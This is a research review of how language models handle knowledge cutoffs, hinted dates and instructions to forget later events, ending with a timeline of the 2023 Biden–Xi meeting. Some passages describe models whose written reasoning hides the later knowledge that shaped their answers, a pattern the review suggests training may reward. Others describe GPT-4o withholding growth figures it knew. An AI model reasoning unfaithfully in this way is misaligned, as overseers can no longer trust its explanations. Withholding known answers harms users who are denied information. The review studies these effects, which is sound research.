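One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B was more likely to generate the correct answer in three of them, so K was 0.375. The researchers had also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge correctness from the model's internal activity, and it ranked all eight pairs correctly.

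The probe's K was a relative 40% higher, on average across the three models, than the best score based on their output probabilities, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Someone who only repeats a question could therefore miss a fact that is present in the parameters. But the probe has to be shown the correct answer, and choosing from a list is easier than producing a name. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) also challenges the claim that internal signals can reliably separate true answers from false ones, since the same training encourages both correct recall and misleading associations.

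Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without access to their internal activity. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original text up to the point where the answer appears. If the model could complete the text, or answer a question placed after it, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted it as known only if the model could also correctly answer direct and reversed questions about it, in different wordings, without the surrounding text.

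The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering without a reasoning step. When models built for reasoning did reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and recalled 63.3% of those, while for the most visited pages it encoded 99.5% and recalled 84.6% of those. An event from the last weeks of a model's training data might be similarly hard to recall, since the data would contain few accounts of it. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time, so they did not test this.

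Their scoring also leaves out refusals. A question's score is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get full marks. Under 5% of the responses in their data went unscored. The findings support the idea of weak knowledge, but they can't show how often a model withholds a fact because of a date. Neither this study nor *Inside-Out* gave the models a hinted cutoff.

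Sometimes older information displaces newer information. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew of the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time, and often gave only the old one. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100%. The date referred to the period the question was about, not to a knowledge cutoff.

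These were outdated answers rather than refusals, but GPT-4o's first answer about Biden and Xi resembles them because it also matched the older text. If the training data included a few later reports, the much larger amount of older text could still have produced that answer, even if the model had not been trained to decline and did not treat the meeting as off limits.

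## What a later date in the prompt changes

In the Vietnamese test, adding a date to the question corrected many outdated answers. A hinted cutoff is instead a claim about how recent the model's knowledge is, but it too can only change how the model uses facts it already has, or make it answer when it lacks the relevant facts.

### Three ways a hint could work

A later cutoff date in the prompt may remove a model's reason to decline a question. Suppose a model's training text runs to December 2023, but the model has learned to refuse questions about anything after October. If the prompt gives the cutoff as the end of November 2023, the model should then answer a question about an event from 15 November. A hint of March 2024 should work equally well, since both dates place the event before the cutoff. The model should make few new mistakes, because it would be stating facts it had already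 learned, and it should still decline questions about events it never read about. A base model has had no post-training, so the hint should have little effect on it.

A hint may also act as a retrieval cue. A model that has just processed "November 2023" becomes more likely to produce words that often appeared near that date in its training text. If so, a November 2023 hint should help more with events from that month than a March 2024 hint would, and changing the hinted month should sometimes change whom the model names as holding an office. This effect doesn't depend on refusals, so it should appear in base models too.

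Finally, a hint may pressure the model to answer. Stating a later cutoff implies that the model ought to know about the months before it, so refusals should fall whether or not the model has the facts, and fabrications should rise along with correct answers. The clearest sign would be confident answers about months after the model's release, when a correct answer can only be a guess. Some models already attempt such questions without a hint. Pęzik and colleagues warn that GPT-OSS-120B's readiness to attempt questions after its last changepoint could lead it to hallucinate more about recent events. A hint could increase attempts much more in a model that declines as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

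These effects can combine, since a hint might make a model attempt more questions and the date in it might then influence the answers. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions without a hint, 16 of them correctly, and 60 with a hint, 40 of them correctly. The hint has added 24 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, so 60% of the added answers are right. A figure near 100% would suggest that the model had been withholding facts it knew well, and a figure no better than guessing would suggest that the hint had only pressured it to answer. At 60%, the model may have withheld some facts and guessed at others, or it may have learned most of them only weakly.

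### Later dates and later facts

The retrieval-cue explanation has the most experimental support. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Set the Clock*, using LLaMa2, a Meta model that is now several generations old. From Wikipedia tables, they built 20,148 questions, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League, that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMa2's pretraining data ran to September 2022, but when the questions contained no date, the 70-billion-parameter version's answers best matched the facts of 2019.

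The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one, counted in tokens:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens ÷ (tokens in the model's answer + tokens in the correct answer)

They calculated this score separately for each year's correct answer, and the scores here are multiplied by 100. They also recorded the best score across all years, which gives credit for an answer that was once right but is now out of date.

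Every prompt began with five example questions and answers. In the basic version, the examples covered facts that don't change, such as the capital of France. To add a date, the researchers wrote "As of year 2022, the answer is" before each answer. In another version, they left the year out but chose examples whose answers were right in 2022, such as that season's Mercedes Formula One drivers, so that the model could infer the year. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

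| Method | Score on 2022 answers | Score on 2021 answers | Best score in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging examples, no year | 17.2 | 19.8 | 55.9 |
| Unchanging examples, "as of year 2021" | 19.2 | 25.3 | 53.7 |
| Unchanging examples, "as of year 2022" | 24.4 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| Examples from 2022, no year | 27.6 | 22.8 | 53.6 |
| Examples from 2022, "as of year 2022" | 27.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 |
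| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers, no year | 27.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 |

Naming the year 2022 in the prompt raised the score on that year's answers by 7.2 points. Adding examples from 2022 increased the gain to 10.2 points, or 59%, although the examples did just as well without the year. The 62% improvement that Zhao and colleagues highlight came from fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training on question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt by only 0.3 points, so prompting alone could achieve most of the same improvement.

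The model's answers partly followed the year named in the prompt. With 2021 in the prompt, it scored about six points higher on 2021 answers than on 2022 answers. With 2022 in the prompt, it scored the same on both, perhaps because its training data ended before the end of 2022. This was a base model answering in a fixed format, so the removal of a trained refusal can't explain the gains.

The later facts were also harder to reach. When the researchers fine-tuned the model towards different years, it did best on 2019, three years before its cutoff. They think the pretraining text covered recent facts too little. Fine-tuning also helped more on popular topics than on obscure ones. If hints work similarly, they should be least reliable for minor events in the last months of the data, which are often what a tester wants to check.

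In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in four base models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They left out chat versions because post-training would have made it harder to tell what the models had stored. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder in posts such as head of government, chief executive and head coach. For each change, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new names, first after a plain question and then after one beginning with "As of" and a date from the new holder's term.

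In 4.1% to 10.3% of the cases where a model could produce the new name, it preferred the old name by default but the new one when the question had a date. A one-line date prefix recovered the new name in 61–81% of these conflicts. Hossain and colleagues had already selected cases in which a date could bring out the newer fact, so the 61–81% doesn't apply to all outdated answers. The models also only had to favour one of two supplied names, which is easier than writing an answer.

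The researchers then copied part of the model's internal activity from the dated question into the undated one. Changing the activity at a single layer switched the preferred name in 72–85% of cases. The date had therefore changed how the model processed the question, and no trained refusal was involved. GPT-4o may have responded to its hint in the same way, but it is a chat model that does decline questions, so the other explanations remain possible.

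### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

A date in the prompt doesn't change everything about how a model treats time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) showed this by measuring in two ways which year a model treats as current. The declarative year is the year the model gives when asked, averaged over ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" The associative year is the year its verb tenses imply.

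To find the associative year, the researchers had the model continue the phrase "In [year] there" for every year in a range. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to write "was". After a year far in the future, it is more likely to write "will". The associative year is the first year for which:

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The associative year forms during pretraining and hardly changes in later training.

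The year a model states comes from post-training. Before post-training, the OLMo2 models gave widely different years across the ten prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, they gave 2023 for every prompt that produced a year. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount, the stated year changed by almost exactly the same amount. This helps explain why models misreport their cutoffs, since the cutoff a model states may reflect the dates in its example conversations more than those in its pretraining text.

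The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the internal activity that linked the year in the phrase to the verb tense. Swapping in its value from another year changed the tense. They found no comparable pathway for the declarative year, because the parts of the model that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

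They then tried to change both the stated year and the associative year, which is the year implied by the model's verb tenses. They put "The current year is" followed by a target year in the system prompt, testing all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such a sentence during fine-tuning stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. For a version with ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. In both versions, the associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. With 2058 in the prompt, for example, the models stated 2058 while their verb tenses implied 2030.

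OLMo2-1B is a small model, and the gap varies widely among larger ones. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its verb tenses matched 53.3% of the targets. Qwen3.5-4B also stated the right year every time, but its tenses matched only 0.6%. The 1.7% figure therefore may not hold for a model like GPT-4o.

Changing the parameters did not reliably move both years either. The researchers fine-tuned eight versions of OLMo2-1B on data with shifted years. Each version stated a year within one year of its target, but the associative year matched the target exactly only for 2029, was one year off for 2041, and fell back to 2022 for 2223. They also tried weight editing, which alters selected parameters directly. Edits aimed at the stated year left verb tenses consistent with the early 2020s. Edits aimed at the tenses brought the associative year within six years of all eight targets but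 left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

Repeating a hinted date shows only that a model can use its prompt. GPT-4o's opening words, "As of my last update in November 2023", repeat such a date, so they are not evidence that its training data reached November. A hint may change a model's statements about its knowledge without changing the associations it learned in pretraining.

The past tense of "They met" is also weak evidence of recall. In a related test, the researchers gave OLMo2 models phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. The models were still most likely to continue in the past tense, even for events years after their training data ended.

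But the study leaves open whether a hint can help a model recall a particular event, such as a meeting or election. It tested whether a system prompt could change a model's sense of the current year, and its prompts didn't mention a knowledge cutoff. The targets were also whole years, whereas the hint to GPT-4o moved the cutoff by one month within 2023.

### Wording and position of the date

The same month can mean different things in a prompt. "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023" describes the model's knowledge, while "Today is 30 November 2023" describes the present. "As of November 2023", placed before a question, sets the period the answer should cover. If a hint works by removing the reason to decline, the cutoff sentence should have a larger effect than the current date. The current date could even make a model with an October cutoff more cautious, because it implies that the model's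 information is a month old. If the hint works as a retrieval cue, all three should have some effect because they all contain the month.

Phan and Nguyen made the most detailed comparison of this kind, although they used true dates from after the Vietnamese reform rather than false cutoffs. They tested 80 old addresses that did not name the province, with a "today is" or "as of" date in either the system prompt or the question. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68–100% of their answers when the system prompt gave today's date. An "as of" date in the question reduced these outdated answers in all eight models with the full set of comparisons, though for one the change was too small to be sure of. For GPT-6, the reduction was 74 percentage points.

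The date's position in the prompt mattered even when the wording stayed the same. Moving the "today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question helped six of the eight models. Putting the "as of" instruction in the system prompt helped only three and made one, GPT-5.6-Terra, worse. With reasoning on, seven of the eight models never gave only the old province when the question included an "as of" date. The researchers suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the present and a date in the question as a limit on what the question is about. They planned these comparisons only after seeing their main results, and most come from single runs.

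If the same is true of hinted cutoffs, the date in the Biden–Xi experiment might have had more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt. No one seems to have tested this. The result could also be different for cutoffs, because developers normally state them in the system prompt and may train their models with cutoffs placed there.

Two results come closer to testing the effect of a stated cutoff. The chat template of Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, the fixed text that wraps each conversation, includes both the model's cutoff and today's date. On questions that included the old province, the model named only the new province for 55% of old addresses with the date lines and 9% without them. Removing the lines takes away both dates, so the difference can't be attributed to the cutoff. Phan and Nguyen also describe WikiRecentChanges, a 2026 benchmark on which adding a prefix with the date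 and the cutoff produced mostly small gains.

Some of a hint's effect may have nothing to do with its date. *Dating the Model* (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as mathematics and translation, changing only the current date in the system prompt. Accuracy changed by up to 14% in mathematical reasoning and up to 6% on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, rewording the system prompt in six ways produced about as much variation as changing the date, which suggests that models react to almost any change in the prompt.

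The Vietnamese results also show that added text can change answers even when it contains no date. A system prompt that only told the model to be a helpful assistant moved some individual results by up to 45 points. When the question included the old province, putting a meaningless phrase before it raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that put the new province first from 65% to 92%. When the question left the old province out, the phrase added at most 8 points for any model tested. To attribute a change to the hinted date, a tester therefore needs to compare the hint with another added sentence that contains no date.

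### Wrong answers that come with the right ones

A later date can also add errors. In the LLaMa2 experiment, adding "as of year 2022" raised the score on 2022 answers. But the score that accepts answers from any year since 2000 fell from 55.9 to 52.8, so the model was giving more answers that had not been right in any of those years. It hardly ever declined to answer, so these errors did not replace refusals. The date may have shifted its answers from older facts that it recalled well to newer ones that it recalled poorly.

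Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem with a different kind of fine-tuning. For each training question, they found the latest year whose answer the model could already produce, and trained the model to give that year before the answer. The best score in any year rose to 57.9, while the score on 2022 answers was 25.7, slightly below that of the model they had fine-tuned only on 2022 answers. The model could fall back on an older fact when it lacked the new one, which a hinted cutoff doesn't allow because it sets a single date for everything.

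A chat model's refusals may prevent many wrong answers. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models about the most recent Olympics, Nobel prizes and other recurring events, without giving a date. The base models never refused. They gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts, an older one to 81% and an invalid one to 15%. After fine-tuning, the models refused 54% of the prompts and gave invalid answers to 5%. If a hint simply made such a model stop refusing, many of the new answers could be outdated or invented.

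The Vietnamese study also shows how a clue in the prompt can produce correct guesses. Three models that did not appear to know about the reform gave the new province in 1–8% of cases when the question contained just a later date. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, their scores rose from zero to between 19% and 43%, probably because they guessed which neighbouring province had absorbed the old one. The question to GPT-4o contained a similar clue because it presupposed a meeting.

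Models that know about a change can apply it too widely. Phan and Nguyen also tested places whose province had stayed the same. For Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, either a later date or a mention of the reorganisation lowered accuracy on these places by 18 to 21 points, because the models assigned them to neighbouring provinces. Testing only places that changed province would have shown the improvement but not these new errors.

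### No test of later cutoffs over many events

No published study appears to have given models a later hinted cutoff and tested them on many dated events. Paleka and colleagues used this kind of hint but published results for only one meeting. Phan and Nguyen tested many facts and models, but all the facts came from one reform, and the dates they supplied were true. The LLaMa2 and office-holder experiments covered thousands of changes but used base models, which do not show the trained refusals that a hint might remove. Other work on prompted cutoffs, such as *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), sets the date earlier and tests whether a model can behave as if it had not learned something.

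As a result, there is no reliable figure for how often a later hinted cutoff turns a denial into a correct answer, or how many fabrications it produces. No one has reported what happens when the hinted cutoff is later than the model's release. That would be the most direct test of whether the hint leads a model to answer when it doesn't know the facts.

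## What happens when the prompt gives an earlier date

When the hinted cutoff is earlier, the tester can first check whether the model learned the fact, which remains unknown when the cutoff is later. They pick an event from well inside the training period and ask about it with no date in the prompt. If the model reliably answers correctly, it has learned the fact. They then repeat the question with a hinted cutoff from before the event. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the model now denies the fact, it is denying something it has learned.

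If a prompt could make a model disregard everything after 2015, researchers could backtest its forecasts on years of questions with known answers, instead of on the few events since its training ended.

### Forgetting on request

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B on 1,667 questions, using two versions of an instruction. Both versions told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed.

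Some questions were directly about a fact that had changed. For example, one prompt gave the model a 2022 cutoff and asked it to name the US president. A model using all its knowledge would answer Donald Trump, but the researchers wanted the answer to be Joe Biden. On such questions, the three models gave the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time.

Other questions asked what a word meant. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean an imitation of a ticking clock, not a video platform. The average success rate on these questions was about 70%.

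The remaining questions depended on a later event that they didn't mention. For example, given a cutoff of 2018, the model had to predict the year of the Tokyo Olympics. Someone in 2018 would have answered 2020, the scheduled year, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the Games to 2021. The average on these questions fell to about 19.2%.

The difference makes sense because the instruction applies directly to the question about the president, where the forbidden fact is the answer itself. In the Olympics question, the forbidden fact is the pandemic, and a model can answer "2021" without mentioning it. To comply, the model has to work out that the 2021 date depends on the pandemic.

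The success rates also depend on generous scoring. For the word meanings, the researchers turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. They then calculated how far an answer leaned towards the old meaning:

lean = similarity to old meaning ÷ (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning)

The instruction succeeded if the lean was higher with it than without it. A rise from 0.40 to 0.41 would therefore count as forgetting, even if the answer still described a video platform.

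For the other questions, the model chose between the earlier and the later answer, and the instruction succeeded if the choice changed. But a model can choose the earlier answer without forgetting anything. If it has learned that the pandemic delayed the Games, it can infer that a person in 2018 would have answered 2020. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The reasoning models may have done better by using information about later events to work out which answer to avoid.

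Even on a generous reading, an earlier date in the prompt only partly suppresses a model's knowledge of later events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites these results as a reason to test models only on economic figures that have not yet been released.

### The same date in two places

The November 2025 version of *The Memorization Problem* describes a test on gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the same version that Paleka and colleagues asked about Biden and Xi. The researchers asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it to use no information from after 2010. They counted an answer as correct if it and the actual growth rate were both above or both below 2.5%, which growth exceeded in about half the quarters.

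GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to the end of 2010 and 98.0% of later quarters, so the instruction seems to have had no effect on its accuracy. Without the artificial cutoff, it was right for only 40% of the quarters after its real cutoff. That sample had just six quarters, and no whole number of correct answers out of six gives 40%, so the figure was probably calculated from five.

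The 98.0% also applies only when the 2010 cutoff appeared in the system prompt alone. The researchers tried putting the cutoff in the user's message, and in both places. The table shows the results for the quarters after 2010.

| Position of the 2010 cutoff | Quarters answered | Quarters declined | Right side of 2.5% | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98.0% | 0.05 |
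| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7% | 0.61 |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% | 0.59 |

With the date in both places, GPT-4o declined to give figures for 38 of 51 quarters. With the date only in the system prompt, it had given all but one, with an average error of 0.05 percentage points. The model had clearly learned these figures, and whether it gave them depended on the wording of the prompt. The count of declined quarters includes answers of "null" or zero and any missing data, but those can't plausibly account for a rise from 1 to 38.

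The larger errors on the quarters the model did answer could mean that it was forecasting from earlier data, or that it was imitating a forecaster who didn't know the result. The paper argues formally that once a model has seen the outcomes, its answers can't be used to tell which it was doing. But the model also became slightly less accurate for years it was allowed to use. Up to 2010, its average error was 0.11 points with the date in the system prompt and 0.27 with the date in both places. An instruction that only blocked later facts should not have reduced accuracy for those years.

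Phan and Nguyen found that true dates usually worked better in the question than in the system prompt, and this experiment suggests the same for an earlier cutoff, though it isn't a general rule. In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 share index on thousands of days, each time telling it in the user's message to use no knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, not much worse than the 0.61% without the instruction. For days after its real cutoff, the error was about 17% either way. With the instruction, the model's figures moved in the right direction from one day to the next 69.6% of the time, down from 80.6%, but a model that had lost access to the later prices would have done far worse.

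### Pretended and true ignorance

Forecasts reveal more than a question about a past growth rate, which has one remembered answer. A model can give a probability that reflects an event's outcome without stating that outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest stated cutoff of any of the models, and 276 had resolved after January 2025, the latest. All nine models could have learned the outcomes of the older questions, but none should have learned those of the newer ones.

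The researchers told every model to use only information available before 1 January 2023. For the older questions, this meant disregarding outcomes in the model's training data, which didn't include the outcomes of the newer ones. The researchers asked each question three times and averaged the probabilities.

They scored each forecast with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores 0.01, and one of 50% always scores 0.25, so lower is better. The gap between pretended and true ignorance is:

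gap = average B on newer questions − average B on older questions

Both averages come from runs that included the instruction. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap between them would be close to zero.

The 52% that Li and colleagues report is this gap as a share of the gap before they gave the instruction. Suppose a model scores 0.100 on the older questions without the instruction and 0.240 on the newer ones with it, a gap of 0.140. If the instruction worsens the score on the older questions to 0.167, it closes 0.067 of the gap, or 48%, and leaves 0.073, or 52%. These scores are invented, but the percentages match the result across the nine models. So the instruction affected the forecasts about half as much as real ignorance would have.

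The instruction closed 91% of the distance for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn the outcomes of heavily reported events more thoroughly, which makes those outcomes harder to suppress. A meeting between two presidents would be one of these events, if the model's training data covered it.

The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of 0.011. The researchers contrast this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, but that figure seems to come from runs without the instruction. With the instruction, they report differences of 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six, an average of about 0.07, which is still about six times the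 human difference.

*Eliciting Knowledge Past a Language Model's Stated Cutoff with Hinted Dates* also compares two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data probably covered most of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. Better general forecasting ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead, because it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both, at 0.23 against 0.21. Question difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, since both models answered the same questions, though the comparison involves only two models.

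### Using a fact without mentioning it

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before giving a probability, then had GPT-4o check the reasoning for anything that people could have known only after the cutoff. It found none in 98.8% of the texts from reasoning models and 98.2% of those from the others. On a sample of 36 texts, its judgements about the cutoff agreed well with those of human readers (kappa = 0.86). The gap remained, and it was larger for the reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

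Suppose a model has read about the fall of a government in late 2023. A tester tells it to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asks how likely the government is to fall within the year. The model writes that the majority is small, the polls are bad and the cabinet is divided, all of which was public in 2022. An analyst at the time would also have had reasons to expect the government to survive, such as a weak opposition. Because the model has learned the outcome, it is more likely to mention the reasons for a fall and to give a high probability. A reader who checks the date of every statement will not detect this effect.

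The model writes its reasoning with the same parameters that hold the outcome, and that reasoning may not list everything that influenced the final number. The same can happen in tasks that don't look like forecasts. *The Memorization Problem* gives the example of judging the tone of a housing article from 2007. A model trained only on text up to that year might call it optimistic, while one that has learned about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative, in a one-word answer that doesn't mention any later event.

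A single forecast seldom shows whether the model is using knowledge of later events. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the probability of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%. Its reasoning described such ceasefires as rare and gave 10–20% as a starting point. No ceasefire came, so the forecast was very good. It could reflect knowledge of 2023, but a careful forecaster without that knowledge might also have gone that low. The researchers pair this case with a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, to which the model gave 45%. The comparison is weak evidence because the second deadline doesn't fall after the model's stated cutoff of January 2025.

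In other cases, a tester can spot the leak by reading the model's answer. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. To detect hidden leaks, a tester needs scores on many questions, including some whose outcomes the model can't have learned.

Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning causes the larger gap in reasoning models. If training rewards both correct answers and compliant explanations, a model may learn to write an acceptable argument for an answer it already has. Their results fit this idea but don't test it, since the three reasoning models differ from the other six in more than their training method.

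### Better prompts and training

Some changes to the prompt make earlier cutoffs work better. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write one or two short sentences before answering. In "self-recall", the model writes that its knowledge ends on a given date, such as 31 December 2020. In "question-recall", it briefly summarizes relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years.

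On the questions that depend on an unmentioned later event, the two sentences together raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0% to 58.6%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead lowered its success rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the longer reasoning brought up the later events. This seems to conflict with the earlier success of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 on such questions, but those models, unlike GPT-4o, were specially trained to reason.

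The starting point of 50.5% is far above the 14.4% that *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* reports for GPT-4o with the same instruction. Asai and colleagues offered four options instead of two and kept only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff. The improvement within their study is therefore more informative than a comparison between the two.

They also built a test from 900 historical events, from the 13th century to the 21st, whose years Llama 3.3 70B had named correctly. They set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the ordinary instruction and 89.5% with the two sentences. But the correct answer was always "No", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test measures how readily the model denies events after the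 cutoff, but doesn't check whether it also starts denying earlier ones.

An answer can count as correct even when the model's reasoning includes information from after the cutoff. In one of their examples, they gave a model a cutoff at the end of 2020 and asked whether El Salvador used Bitcoin as legal tender. Thinking step by step, the model wrote that the country's legislature had passed the law on 9 June 2021, then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No".

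Self-recall may also have affected GPT-4o's second answer about Biden and Xi, which began by repeating the hinted date. If stating a limit strengthens its effect on the rest of an answer, that opening may have made the model more likely to treat November as a month it could discuss. Asai and colleagues tested only earlier dates, so this is a guess.

Training can go further than prompting. Ding, Wu and colleagues (*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 review possible answers to questions with a cutoff date, point out any facts from after that date and judge whether each answer was acceptable. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to write such reviews. In the test, the models answered questions without writing a review first.

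With this training, the share of answers that revealed the later outcome fell from 76.75% to 0.75% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 69.80% to 5.80% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The rates for three early 2026 models without this training were 20.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.25% for GPT-5.4 and 42.00% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The gains were smaller in longer, Wikipedia-style texts, where the share of claims from after the cutoff fell from 21.82% to 14.04% for the smaller Qwen model and from 23.34% to 11.76% for the larger.

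Ding and colleagues count any answer that matches the real outcome as a leak, even if the model guessed it. This matters most when the cutoff falls just before the event. GPT-5.4's leak rate was 49.60% when the cutoff was one day before the event and 7.19% when it was thirty days before. Some of that difference may come from outcomes that were predictable the day before. Gemini's rate fell only from 44.00% to 40.52%, which is harder to explain by guessing.

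The wording and position of the date affected the results here as well. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and a date before the question worked better than one after it. The trained models were much less sensitive to these differences. But the tests score only what a model writes, so the trained models may have learned not to mention later facts while still using them. No one has yet checked whether such training also closes the gap that Li and colleagues found in forecasts.

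### What a denial can hide

In these experiments, a date in the prompt affects what a model says more than what knowledge it uses. It does have some effect on the knowledge used, since the instruction in the Metaculus test moved forecasts about halfway to what they should have been without later knowledge. But a model can leave a fact out of its answer and still be influenced by it. GPT-4o also declined to give dozens of growth figures that it could state almost exactly under a different prompt.

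GPT-4o could therefore have known about the Biden–Xi meeting when it denied it, but the experiments can't show that it knew. They all rely on facts that the models had very probably learned, and some of the researchers confirmed this by asking without a cutoff. We have no such confirmation for the Biden–Xi meeting, because GPT-4o denied it when asked without a hint.

The instructions were also much stronger than a stated cutoff. They told the models to ignore what they knew, while GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff was at most a date it had learned in training or received in a line of the prompt. A later date would also not necessarily bring back what an earlier date suppresses. A model can follow an earlier cutoff by leaving something out, but a later cutoff encourages it to answer even if it has no knowledge of the event.

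## Was the Biden–Xi answer recalled or guessed?

With the November hint, GPT-4o put the Biden–Xi meeting on 15 November 2023, during the APEC summit in San Francisco. Newspapers had printed some of those details well before November, and a model could repeat them without being trained on any text from after its stated cutoff. Whether the answer is evidence of recall therefore depends on when each detail became public.

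### When each detail became public

The summit's city and week were public a year ahead. In November 2022, the White House (2022) announced that the APEC leaders would meet in San Francisco in the week of 12 November 2023. The rest came out over the two months before the meeting:

- 15 September 2023: APEC (2023) opened media registration for its Economic Leaders' Week and gave the dates as 11–17 November.
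- 5 October: The Washington Post reported that the White House was planning a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco the next month, according to Reuters' *Biden plans November meeting with China's Xi* (2023).
- 6 October: Biden told reporters that no one had set up a meeting, "but it is a possibility". Semafor's *Biden and Xi plan to meet in San Francisco next month* also quoted officials who called the plans "pretty firm".
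- 27 October: The White House (2023) announced that Biden would travel to San Francisco on 14 November. The same day, American and Chinese officials agreed in principle on a meeting during the summit. They had not settled the exact day or the venue, according to an unnamed US official cited in a report that the Las Vegas Sun carried.
- 31 October: The White House press secretary confirmed the plan without giving a day. Important details were still open, according to Reuters' *White House aims for Biden-Xi meeting in San Francisco in November* (2023).
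- 8 November: The Japanese news agency Kyodo, citing an unnamed US official, reported that the talks would take place on 15 November. The Japan Times (2023) carried the report. NDTV's *Biden Likely To Meet Xi Jinping In San Francisco On November 15* (2023) gave the same day, also from unnamed sources, and noted that neither side had formally announced it.
- 10 November: The White House announced the date in its *Statement from Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre on the U.S.-PRC Leaders Summit* (2023), and CBS News' *Biden to meet with Chinese President Xi Jinping Nov. 15* reported it the same day.
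- 15 November: The two presidents met in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).

Paleka and colleagues date the announcement to 8 November, citing The Japan Times. The official announcement came two days later, but 8 November is the right date for judging recall, because from then on a web crawler could have collected a page that named the day.

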